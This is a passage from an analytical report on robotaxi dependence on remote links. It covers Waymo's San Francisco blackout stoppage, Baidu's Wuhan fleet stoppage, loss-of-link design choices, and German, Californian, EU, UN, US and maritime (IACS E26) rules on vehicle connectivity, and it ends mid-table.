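A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). The outage began shortly after 1 pm, according to AP's *Power restored to most in San Francisco after massive outage* (2025), although Waymo noticed some dark traffic lights from noon. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area.

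The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with one from the city's transport agency (SFMTA), *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency also filed on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency managers.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Waymo's cars meet the first dark traffic lights and, by its account, have no notable trouble with them |
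| 2.20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic; firefighters have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way; it arrives 40 minutes late |
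| 5.43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a street near a working fire; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| About 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |
| The next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still off |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day. The filing adds that they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stop where a car needs outside help to proceed. In more than 96% of these, the car then drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at most 64. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026)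 counts at least 63 such retrievals. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is for stops, and one car could stop several times.

Waymo points out, fairly, that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, but the count also treats a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. The city's records show the consequences better. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes the true number of incidents was considerably higher, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold.

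The reports probably peaked after the suspension because it only stopped new trips. Cars already stuck stayed where they were, and those returning to a depot still had to get through dark junctions.

Waymo says that it "directed our fleet to pull over and park" before returning the cars to their depots in waves. Someone malicious could perhaps use the same remote channel to halt the whole fleet, as happened to Baidu's cars in Wuhan three months later. The order was sensible on 20 December, but it shows that isolating the steering and brakes does not remove the danger that most worried Templeton.

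### Backlog or failing mobile networks

In its blog post and its filing, Waymo blames a backlog, saying that too many cars requested confirmation at once and the assistants fell behind. Neither document mentions the mobile network. However, a day before the blog post, a Waymo spokesperson had attributed some of the delays to the scale of the power cut and its "impact on local connectivity", according to an article reposted by LightSource.

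Others suspected from the start that network problems had contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had knocked out mobile networks, and that experts on self-driving technology thought the cars had lost contact with their remote assistants. Dnistran (2025), in *Here's Why Waymo's Robotaxis Freaked Out During The San Francisco Outage*, asked Waymo whether slow mobile data had played a part, but the article doesn't include a reply from the company.

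Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who specializes in automated driving, suggests other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars may have rejected everything the assistants recommended, or Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He also noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. Even if an assistant answered its request, a blocked car couldn't move until the car in front did.

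The backlog of requests was probably the main cause. Waymo counted a surge in requests, so many of the cars' links must have been working. A car that had lost its link entirely should also have looked for somewhere to pull over, but many stopped in traffic. A slow network could still have contributed, because if camera images reached the assistants slowly, each request would have taken longer to answer and the queue would have grown.

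A backlog also fails to explain the car at the substation, which was in the way almost three hours before the surge.

The surge came about four hours after the power failed, but this timing does little to identify its cause. The sun set shortly before five that day, and unlit junctions may have been harder for the cars to judge in the dark. But backup batteries at mobile masts often last only a few hours, so some masts could have failed at around the same time.

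Waymo told Markey that it logs every interaction between an assistant and a car, so it could probably tell whether requests were slow to reach the assistants' centres because of the network, or arrived promptly and then waited in the queue because there were too few assistants. The cause determines whether a second mobile network or more assistants would help.

### How quickly a queue builds up

Some invented figures show how a system that copes easily on a normal day can fail within an hour. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. One assistant can answer 120 requests an hour, so all of them together can answer:

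20 × 120 = 2,400 requests an hour

On a normal day each car sends one request an hour. The 800 requests take up a third of the assistants' capacity, and hardly any car has to wait. Now suppose that dark traffic lights raise this to five requests per car. The cars send 4,000 an hour, and the number of unanswered requests grows by:

4,000 − 2,400 = 1,600 every hour

After one hour, a new request would go to the back of a queue that takes 40 minutes to clear.

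This calculation assumes that cars keep sending requests at the same rate whether or not anyone answers. A car waiting at a junction doesn't meet any new junctions, so in practice the queue would level off. Suppose instead that each car drives for 12 minutes, sends a request and waits for the answer before driving on. The assistants answer 40 requests a minute, so they need 20 minutes to get through all 800 cars. Each car therefore spends 12 minutes of every 20 driving and the other 8 waiting:

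800 × 8/20 = 320 cars standing still at any moment

The assistants are working flat out the whole time, and the cars' driving software has not failed at all.

Doubling the staff or halving the number of requests would clear this queue. Taking a little over 300 cars off the road would also clear it, but the company would have to act early, because the cars need to cross dark junctions to get home. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in its reply to Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, when they have too much to do, makes fewer cars available, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre.

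### Changes and official responses

Waymo has mostly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there the reason the lights are out and lets them cross intersections with fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights also sets off an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. SFCTA reports that Waymo has given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to rank problems by urgency.

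These changes would probably have helped on 20 December, but the blackout notice comes from outside the car. A car that loses its signal before the notice arrives will hesitate as much as before. The notice also makes cars less cautious, so Waymo has to make sure nobody else can send one. Waymo could avoid both problems by having the car infer a blackout itself, for example after passing three dark junctions in a row.

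The official inquiries have focused on preparing for emergencies. At a conference held by the state regulator in January 2026, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later told the regulator that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator to address in its current rulemaking. San Francisco disagreed, and wants the state to require companies to prepare emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, test those plans in joint exercises, and share data on where and for how long their cars stop.

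At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologized for the disruption and again cited the surge in requests. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many assistants it has per operating car, or when it would have more capacity. Outsiders therefore cannot do the queue calculation with real numbers.

### Whether the cars had to wait

The cars' dependence on assistants was at least partly a design choice. They already had a rule for dead traffic lights: treat the junction as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Waymo says it added the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and is now adapting them to its larger fleet. It hasn't said how many of the 7,000 crossings involved a confirmation, so it is hard to judge how well the cars would have managed alone. Without the check, a car would sometimes cross when it shouldn't, but Waymo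 evidently thinks this risk is now small enough to accept more often.

The cars' onboard software did all of the driving, but at some junctions it could not resolve an uncertainty and needed a person to do so. Removing the modems would not have changed this. However, cars with no connection might have blocked fewer junctions than cars waiting for slow answers, because Waymo's cars are designed to pull over when they lose contact. A car waiting for an answer still has a working link, so it stays where it is.

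Smith doubts that pausing in a traffic lane should count as a minimal risk condition. He argues that a car that does this where a human driver would not may belong in level 3, a lower category of automation in which a person has to be ready to take over. Waymo could deal with much of the problem by having its cars treat a long wait for an answer as a lost connection. After a minute, say, the car would apply the four-way-stop rule if the junction looked clear, and otherwise pull over to the kerb.

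## Baidu's robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan in March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. In San Francisco three months earlier, many of Waymo's cars had stood waiting for overloaded remote assistants. The cars in Wuhan may have lost all contact with Baidu's servers, or they may have obeyed an order to stop. An owner who cut the link would prevent remote orders from stopping the cars, but the loss of contact could itself make them stop.

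### The evening of 31 March

Police began receiving calls about stationary Apollo Go cars at about 8.57 pm, according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. Early the next morning the police said that a system failure was the likely cause, that all passengers had left the cars safely and that nobody was injured.

The count of at least 100 stopped cars comes from a video of a traffic police officer, quoted by Reuters in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Other estimates run from 80 to about 200. Baidu has more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to heise's *System failure at Baidu stops robotaxis on the street in Wuhan*, so most of the fleet may not have stopped. Nobody has published how many cars were on the road at the time.

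Three passengers described what happened inside the cars. Lu Guanggu's taxi stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. About half an hour later, an automated voice message gave the cause as a "network issue", he told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Lorries were passing on both sides, and his SOS calls failed, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. Some time after 10 pm the car drove itself to the shoulder. He stayed inside until the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived at around 11.

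A passenger named Zhou told reporters that her car had signaled a problem from the start of the ride, but drove for more than ten minutes before it stopped on an elevated road. A passing traffic officer helped her out. The third passenger's car stopped after turning a corner, and its screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an agent, who blamed a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The door opened normally and the passenger walked away.

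Getting out was much more dangerous for passengers whose taxis had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some people stayed in their cars for this reason. Videos show other vehicles running into the back of stationary taxis.

### Competing explanations

The police called their finding preliminary, and "system failure" could describe a fault in the servers, the network or the cars. The messages about a network issue are more specific, but customer service may use that phrase for any fault whose cause it doesn't know.

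Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought the cars had probably lost communication with Baidu's servers and control room. He told Wang this was a more likely reason for so many cars stopping together than a failure of the driving software. His argument is reasonable, but it is based on the pattern of the stoppage rather than Baidu's records. A bad software update could also affect many cars at once.

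The passengers' accounts give his view some support. Lu's car later drove to the shoulder, so its steering and sensors must have been working by then. The third passenger's SOS call got through, so the mobile network was working in at least one place, unless the button uses a separate connection. This suggests the fault was in Baidu's servers rather than the mobile masts, though three passengers are a very small sample.

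In a rival account, the link worked and Baidu's staff used it to stop the cars. Carscoops (2026) cites an unnamed source who said engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* attributes the same story to the investigation's preliminary findings, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, and adds that the engineers acted without authorization. An order to stop on the spot would explain why the cars didn't look for a shoulder first, but it fits less well with Zhou's ten minutes of warnings. Both accounts could be true if the data collection overloaded the servers, but no report says it did.

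Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its conclusions, and NOWnews expected a final investigation report by the end of May. By 23 July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. In early September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not explained the fault or its repairs. The cause has not been established, though some articles treat it as settled. One of them, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that a lost cloud connection triggered the cars' fallback but gives no source.

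The two accounts call for different fixes. If the cars lost their link, Baidu needs to change how they behave when disconnected. If engineers stopped them, it needs safeguards on remote commands, such as requiring a second person to approve any order to more than a few cars. In both cases, it would help to have on-board software that prevented the cars from parking in a moving traffic lane except in a real emergency.

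### What a car can do when it loses its link

A robotaxi's designers can choose among four basic loss-of-link behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the car needs on board | The danger it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | A way to detect the loss, brakes, hazard lights | Rear-end collisions, blocked roads, passengers stuck in traffic |
| Pull over | Full sensing and steering, and a map or other means of finding a safe place | A few minutes of driving with no outside help or stop command |
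| Finish the trip | The destination, a map of the whole route, and rules for closures, dark traffic lights and police signals | A longer period without a stop command, and situations the software cannot resolve |
| Continue indefinitely | All of the above, plus a way to take bookings, find a charger and diagnose its own faults | Outdated maps, unrepaired software, and no way to recall the car |

Stopping at once is the easiest behaviour to build and test. It may be acceptable for a slow vehicle on a quiet street, but it is a poor choice on a ring road. A driver travelling at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 33 metres before braking. Hard braking takes about another 35 metres, so a driver who notices a stationary taxi less than 70 metres ahead will hit it or have to swerve.

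Zhu thinks the cars should ideally have pulled over. Lu's car eventually did, so it was evidently able to. Wang reports that Lu's car moved only after the SOS system responded, so it may have been waiting for permission. If so, it stayed in the traffic lane for so long because of a design choice, not a limit of its driving ability. Driving to an exit 2 km away at 60 km/h takes two minutes, which seems a small risk for a car that normally drives itself for much longer without advice.

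Most passengers would probably prefer that a car cut off from the company try to finish its trip, but the company couldn't warn the car about a flooded underpass. The car would still need to be able to pull over, because it may meet something it cannot handle. Continuing to operate after that trip adds little for a taxi, because the passengers already aboard would have arrived and the car would be taking new ones with nobody able to help them.

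Designers can combine these behaviours with a timer. A car might ignore a lost connection for a few seconds, refuse new passengers after 30 seconds, and look for somewhere to park after several minutes. Without some tolerance, it could get stranded whenever it lost its connection in a tunnel.

The car also has to recognize when it has lost a remote service it needs. A server can keep sending a heartbeat signal after the service that responds to the car's requests has crashed, so the signal should come from that service.

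Smaller stoppages of this kind had already happened in San Francisco. In June 2022, several cars run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, blocked a street there, reportedly after losing contact with a company server. Cruise robotaxis also stopped together in North Beach in August 2023, which the company blamed on poor mobile connectivity during a music festival.

A different kind of accident led to the end of Cruise's robotaxi business. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

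### Why a shared server stops many cars together

If each of 1,000 cars has a modem that fails independently 0.1% of the time, one car is offline on average, and the chance of 100 being offline together is practically zero. If the modems never fail but all the cars depend on one server that is down 0.1% of the time, the average is still one car, but all 1,000 go offline together for about nine hours a year.

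The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) calls this a correlated failure and contrasts it with a fault in a single vehicle. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, told the BBC that driverless cars may be safer on average than human drivers but can "still go wrong in completely new ways".

A server failure stops traffic only if the cars all respond to it in the same way, which they usually do because they run the same software. If the rule is to stop at once, they block many roads within seconds. If the rule is to pull over, they leave traffic at different times as each finds a space, although a busy road may not have enough shoulder for all of them.

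Dividing the cars among ten separate servers would limit most failures to about 100 cars. Dividing them would not help if all ten received the same faulty update or relied on the same login service. A backup server has the same weakness. A partial server failure might explain why only some of the Wuhan fleet stopped, but nothing published shows how Baidu arranges its servers.

Recovery is slow because the stranded cars also share a support team. If 20 workers each need half an hour to reach and free a car (invented figures), 100 cars take two and a half hours. The five-minute promise on the screen could be realistic for a single breakdown but not for a hundred at once. Phone lines get overloaded too. One passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

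### The permit suspension and the return to service

In April 2026 China reportedly stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without needing a human to take over. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, another Bloomberg story, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Existing services could continue, but Baidu's service in Wuhan remained closed during the investigation. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their services were running normally. Reuters could not immediately verify the suspension, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

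The ministries also told local governments to review their own pilot schemes and strengthen safety monitoring. Safety concerns prompted the 2026 suspension, whereas an earlier freeze, in late 2024, followed protests in Wuhan by people who feared that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs.

Permits gradually began to return in some cities after the industry-wide review ended in late June. Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company, received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen. This permit is better sourced than other parts of the account because Momenta announced it directly.

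A proposed mandatory national safety standard for automated driving deals more directly with lost connections. According to 凤凰网, its drafters finished the version for final approval on 16 June. If communications become unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system must carry out a "reasonable" control strategy and cannot rely on a remote assistant to solve the problem. This would rule out waiting indefinitely for an answer. As 凤凰网 summarises the rule, however, a "reasonable" strategy might still include stopping in a traffic lane, and the requirement would not stop an engineer from sending a harmful order over a working link.

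Wuhan residents began seeing Apollo Go cars on the streets again in early July, some with safety drivers aboard. By 3 August passengers could reportedly book rides in the economic development zone and in the districts of Caidian and Hanyang. FintecDaily described a limited restart in early September, mainly on simpler roads away from the busy centre. Users in the development zone completed trips, but some in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car. Baidu has not said whether a car that loses its connection on a ring road would now pull over.

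## Laws that require or forbid a vehicle's outside connections

German law requires every driverless car to have a connection, so an owner who removes the modem may not run the car on public roads, even if it drives well without one. A car that loses its connection must stop in the safest place it can find and switch on its hazard lights. California has comparable rules, and the European Union requires a mobile modem even in ordinary cars. The US federal government instead restricts who may supply the connection.

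### Germany's compulsory radio link

Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act lists the equipment a driverless car must carry. In a 2021 committee text from the Bundestag, the national parliament, item 10 requires radio links that are sufficiently stable and protected against unauthorized interference, especially the link to the car's "technical supervisor". If the link breaks, or someone accesses it without permission, the car must put itself into the fallback state.

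The technical supervisor is a person who assists the car remotely and can deactivate it or approve unusual manoeuvres. An ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets out the details. Supervisors need a technical qualification such as an engineering degree, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. When a traffic situation stops the car, its software can propose ways to continue. The software must check any manoeuvre the supervisor chooses and may not carry out one that would endanger people.

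Under the ordinance, a driverless car should need its supervisor only in exceptional situations, but it must keep the link up all the time. This requirement makes the car depend on the network far more than its software does. With the invented figures used earlier, it would raise the failure rate from 1 trip in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000.

Item 10 doesn't specify how many seconds without a signal count as a broken link, so designers seem to have some room to let a car drive through a short tunnel. The duty to react to unauthorized access is harder to meet, because the car first has to detect the intrusion. Both duties also leave the car open to jamming. German lawmakers evidently preferred that risk to having cars on the road that nobody can stop.

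A car without a steering wheel and pedals can leave the fallback state only when the supervisor initiates it, and the supervisor must first investigate why the car stopped and whether it had to. A car that loses its link for a minute therefore can't set off again as soon as the signal returns. If 100 cars stopped together, as in Wuhan, and five supervisors each spent five minutes per car (invented figures), the last car would move after 100 minutes. When a stopped car endangers traffic, the ordinance requires someone to remove it from the road at once and allows the investigation to follow later from the stored data.

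A car without conventional controls must also use the link to report any technical impairment to its supervisor immediately. In certain situations, the car must send stored data straight to the authorities over a wide-area network. The ordinance recommends routing data through one secure control unit that acts as a gateway, and it requires encryption based on open, established standards. In the terms used earlier, the law requires gating and rules out full isolation.

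Parliament amended the law in 2026 but did not remove the link duty. The bill lets an EU type approval for automated vehicles replace the German operating approval (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). A car approved this way must still meet the equipment list. In the ordinance, the version that parliament adopted on 26 March changes only the section on test vehicles (Bundestag, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). The amended Road Traffic Act took effect on 1 July, according to Denner's *Points trading banned* (2026).

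In practice, the owners with these duties are companies. Kleemann and Arzt argued in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* (2021) that a private person who wants a car for their own use could hardly fulfil them. The owner must have the car checked every day before service and fully inspected every 90 days. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, calls the fixed 90-day interval disproportionate in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), because the cars continuously diagnose themselves. That argument would be weaker for an isolated car, which can detect a fault but cannot report it to anyone outside.

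### California's orders to leave an area

California's 2018 rules for driverless cars required a link that let a remote operator monitor the car's location and status and talk to its passengers. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a broad revision on 28 April 2026, and the provisions on emergency response took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

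The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out two duties that depend on communications. The first requires companies to respond to calls from police, firefighters and ambulance crews within 30 seconds. Waymo would have missed this limit during San Francisco's power cut, when dispatchers' calls to its hotline lasted about five minutes on average.

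The second duty applies when a local emergency official sends the manufacturer an electronic message marking out an emergency zone. Within two minutes, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave the zone or stay out. The DMV warns that it may restrict or suspend a manufacturer's permit if its cars violate the zone.

Commenters objected that an earlier draft of the DMV's rules went further than the underlying state law, AB 1777. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explains that it changed the definition of an "avoidance area" to match the law, which requires a manufacturer to "issue direction" to its fleet. Read narrowly, the law only requires the manufacturer to send the order, even if a disconnected car never receives it. But the car might then drive into the fire scene, and the company could still face action over its permit.

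California's zone order requires companies to be able to command many cars remotely at once, the capability that Templeton, who argued for the disconnected car, most wanted to prevent. Someone who forged an official's message might clear every robotaxi from a district, or trap a car whose only way out crosses the forbidden area. The company therefore needs to verify who sent the message and still act on it within two minutes.

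A court might strike down part of the California rules. The permit conditions include a two-way voice device for emergencies and a visible sign that the automated system is driving. The law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that these conditions may intrude on vehicle design, which the federal road safety agency regulates. If a court agreed, companies might no longer have to fit the voice device, but they would still have to answer calls and direct their fleets.

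### Emergency calls in European cars

The EU's connection rule also covers cars with human drivers. Since 31 March 2018, every newly approved type of car or light van has needed eCall, a system that dials the emergency number 112 when sensors detect a serious crash. Anyone in the vehicle can also start a call with a button. In either case, eCall needs a mobile modem to send a short message with the time, the position and the vehicle's identity, and then to open a voice connection to the emergency centre.

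The eCall regulation forbids constant tracking, and a system built only for eCall can stay off the mobile network until a crash or a press of the emergency button activates it. If a car's only modem worked this way, the car would be nearly isolated in daily use, because the manufacturer couldn't send it commands while the modem was off the network. But most carmakers also sell connected services, and where a single modem handles both these and eCall, the owner can't remove one without losing the other.

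The eCall regulation applies to manufacturers seeking approval for a new type of car. It deals less with owners who remove the modem years later, although EU rules on periodic vehicle inspections now list eCall among the items to check. The regulation does not cover city buses, so it would not stop Ruter from removing the SIM cards from its Yutong buses.

### Whether an isolated car can meet UN security rules

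United Nations Regulations 155 and 156 set common requirements for cybersecurity and software updates, but neither requires a car to have a modem. The EU has applied both to all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not use the UN system of vehicle approval.

Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to run an audited system for managing cyber risks. The manufacturer must identify the threats to each type of vehicle, protect against them, watch for attacks on vehicles already on the road and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Removing a radio link is a legitimate way to reduce a threat, but it slows monitoring because a workshop would have to download the isolated car's logs. If the car visited the workshop once a year, an attack through its diagnostic socket might go unnoticed for months.

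Regulation 156 covers updates by cable as well as by radio. The manufacturer must protect the software from tampering and keep track of which version affects which legal approval. Over-the-air updates must meet further conditions; for example, if an update fails, the car must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. A car updated only in the workshop avoids these conditions, so it may be slightly easier to approve.

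Isolating a car with a human driver is therefore compatible with the UN rules, apart from the delay in spotting attacks and delivering fixes. But in Germany, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr ordinance applies most of Regulation 155 to driverless cars alongside the duty to keep a radio link, so manufacturers must include the link and secure it.

### The American rule on Chinese and Russian suppliers

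In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule on connected vehicles. It covers companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The department feared that the two governments could use such companies to collect data from American cars or to manipulate the cars remotely. The rule took effect on 17 March 2025, and its bans start in stages.

| What the rule bans | Start |
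|---|---|
| Importing or selling cars that contain connectivity or automated-driving software from these companies | Model year 2027 |
| Sales of new connected cars by manufacturers with these ties, even if they build the cars in the United States | Model year 2027 |
| Importing connectivity hardware from these companies | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

American carmakers usually start selling a model year's cars in the preceding summer or autumn, so the first two bans already affect cars in showrooms in late 2026. Software that existed before 17 March 2026 is exempt as long as no company with these ties maintains or alters it after that date. Cars already on the road are unaffected.

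The rule defines connectivity equipment as hardware or software that directly enables radio communication above 450 megahertz. This includes mobile modems, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, but excludes most tyre-pressure sensors and many key fobs, which use lower frequencies. The rule also exempts equipment that can only receive, such as satellite positioning units and broadcast radios.

The exemption makes sense if the main worry is data leaving the car, since a receiver can't send anything. A rule with this exemption protects less well against manipulation. A one-way signal can still influence a vehicle, as in Breivik and Tjomsland's example of a speed limiter that depends on satellite positioning, and a crafted broadcast could also exploit a flaw in the receiver's software. But it is much harder to target one car by broadcast, and to find out whether the attack worked, than it is over a two-way link.

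The rule covers only vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it would not keep out a full-size Yutong bus. The Commerce Department planned to deal with heavy vehicles separately, but in early 2026 the Trump administration reportedly paused a measure against Chinese electric trucks and buses.

### Why the rule restricts suppliers

The department could in principle have let Chinese companies sell cars with the modem removed, and the rule leaves a narrow opening for this. A car with a human driver and no two-way radio above 450 megahertz contains no banned connectivity equipment, so a Chinese company could perhaps sell one. It could not sell a driverless car this way, because the ban covers automated-driving software whether or not the car is connected.

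Lawmakers have a good reason to control who supplies a car's software rather than cut the car's outside connections. Cutting them doesn't remove harmful code that was already in the driving software when the car left the factory. Knowing who wrote the software helps with this risk, although it doesn't prove that the code is safe.

Ease of enforcement is probably another reason for regulating supply chains instead of requiring isolation. Carmakers and importers have to file declarations about their supply chains, which officials can audit from an office. To check isolation, officials would have to look for hidden radios in millions of cars, and Ruter had to take two buses inside a mountain to test them. A general isolation requirement would also have conflicted with California's rules, and most buyers would have lost navigation, remote diagnostics and quick recall fixes.

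The American approach is weak because it leaves the connection in place. An intruder can break into an approved supplier's servers, and a trusted company can make mistakes. The robotaxis that blocked San Francisco's streets in 2023 and 2025 belonged to American companies. Unlike a filter on the car or a second approval for fleet-wide orders, restricting suppliers does not limit how many cars one command can stop.

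At least for remote driving, Germany requires a communications link and also requires both the remote driver and the equipment they use to be in Germany. This puts the driver within reach of German courts and police, even if a foreign company made the car.

### A driverless taxi without its modem

Suppose a German taxi company owns a driverless car with no steering wheel, and a technician removes its only modem overnight. The next morning's check has to begin with a test drive, but without a link to its supervisor the car should stay in the fallback state. A person would have to move it at walking pace, using a hand-held control from within 6 metres.

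If the company altered the software so that the car drove anyway, it would breach several duties at once:

- The car would lack equipment that the Road Traffic Act requires, so running it driverless on a public road would be unlawful from the first trip.
- The company would have changed the car without the consent of the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal vehicle authority. The authority must revoke the car's operating approval if the change means that it no longer meets the conditions.
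- The supervisor could no longer deactivate the car or approve manoeuvres. The authority responsible for the car's operating area must then revoke the permit for that area.
- Without an area permit, the company must take the car out of registration immediately. This would apply even if the car had a steering wheel and a human wanted to drive it.

So the taxi may not carry passengers, even if it drives perfectly. Continuing without the approval or the area permit is an offence punishable by a fine. The company could still use the car on private land, because the ordinance covers only public roads.

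German law allows one way to test an isolated driverless car on the road. The federal authority can exempt test vehicles from the equipment list, including the radio link, for an initial period of up to four years. The exemption requires a technical supervisor on site and a way to deactivate the system at any time and override it locally. A company could use the exemption to measure how often the car needs outside help, but it would still have to pay someone to accompany the car.

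The other rules treat the same removal very differently.

| Rule | What the removal affects | Whether the taxi may still carry passengers |
|---|---|---|
| California's driverless-vehicle rules | Voice contact with emergency crews and orders to leave an area | Almost certainly not without a driver, and the company risks its permit |
| EU eCall | Calls to 112, if the same modem makes them | Depends on national law; the car may have trouble at its next inspection |
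| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Remote monitoring and over-the-air updates | Yes, as far as these rules are concerned |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Nothing, because it governs imports and sales | Yes, as far as this rule is concerned |

In Germany, an owner who mainly distrusts the manufacturer has a better option than removing the modem. The law requires a link to a technical supervisor, but the owner appoints this supervisor and can do the job personally if qualified. A taxi company could therefore ask the federal authority to approve a car that communicates only with the company's own control room and receives the manufacturer's updates by cable. The company would still depend on the manufacturer for training and repair information. This would be much harder in California, where the manufacturer holds the permit and has to send the fleet its orders.

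## International rules for isolating a ship's control systems

A ship that loses its radio link can't simply stop somewhere safe, as German law requires a driverless car to do. Two sets of international rules cover ships that lose or cut their connections. Classification societies, which check whether ships meet technical standards, set rules for the control systems of new ships, almost all of which have crews. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets rules for ships that can run partly or wholly without a crew. The two sets are fairly compatible on a ship with a few people aboard, but a ship with nobody aboard has no one to carry out some of the societies' requirements.

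The classification societies' international association, IACS, sets out their rules in *Cyber resilience of ships* (2023), usually called E26. IACS members apply E26 to ships ordered on or after 1 July 2024, including cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) on international voyages. IACS withdrew the first version, from April 2022, before it took effect, and published the current one in November 2023. There seems to be no later revision. *IACS URs for cybersecurity and their implications for newbuildings* (2026), a webinar announcement from the Norwegian classification society DNV, still gives the 2024 start date. It describes the rules too broadly as applying to all ships, since E26 is only guidance for warships, fishing vessels and small cargo ships.

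### How E26 divides up a ship

E26 covers the computers that control physical equipment such as the engines, rudder, anchors, power supply and fire extinguishers, as well as the navigation and communication systems. The shipyard must group these computers into security zones. Each zone must either be air-gapped or connect to other networks through a device, such as a firewall or one-way link, that passes only traffic on an approved list. Navigation and communication systems may not share a zone with machinery or cargo systems. Wireless devices need their own zones, and systems outside E26's scope, such as the passengers' internet, normally have to be physically separate.

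Ruter had to trace the communication routes into its Yutong bus itself. E26 requires the shipyard to draw every such route into a ship on a diagram, and the owner to keep the diagram up to date for the life of the ship. The diagram shows anyone who later wants to isolate the engine controls which cables to disconnect.

E26 also gives shipyards a reason to leave some systems unconnected. A classification society may exempt a computer from the requirements if a risk assessment supports this and the computer has no network connection or accessible ports, is in a controlled area and doesn't combine several of the ship's functions.

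### What the shipyard has to prove

Three of E26's requirements deal with keeping the ship safe after an attacker has got in.

| Requirement | What has to work | Evidence at the design stage | Test before delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
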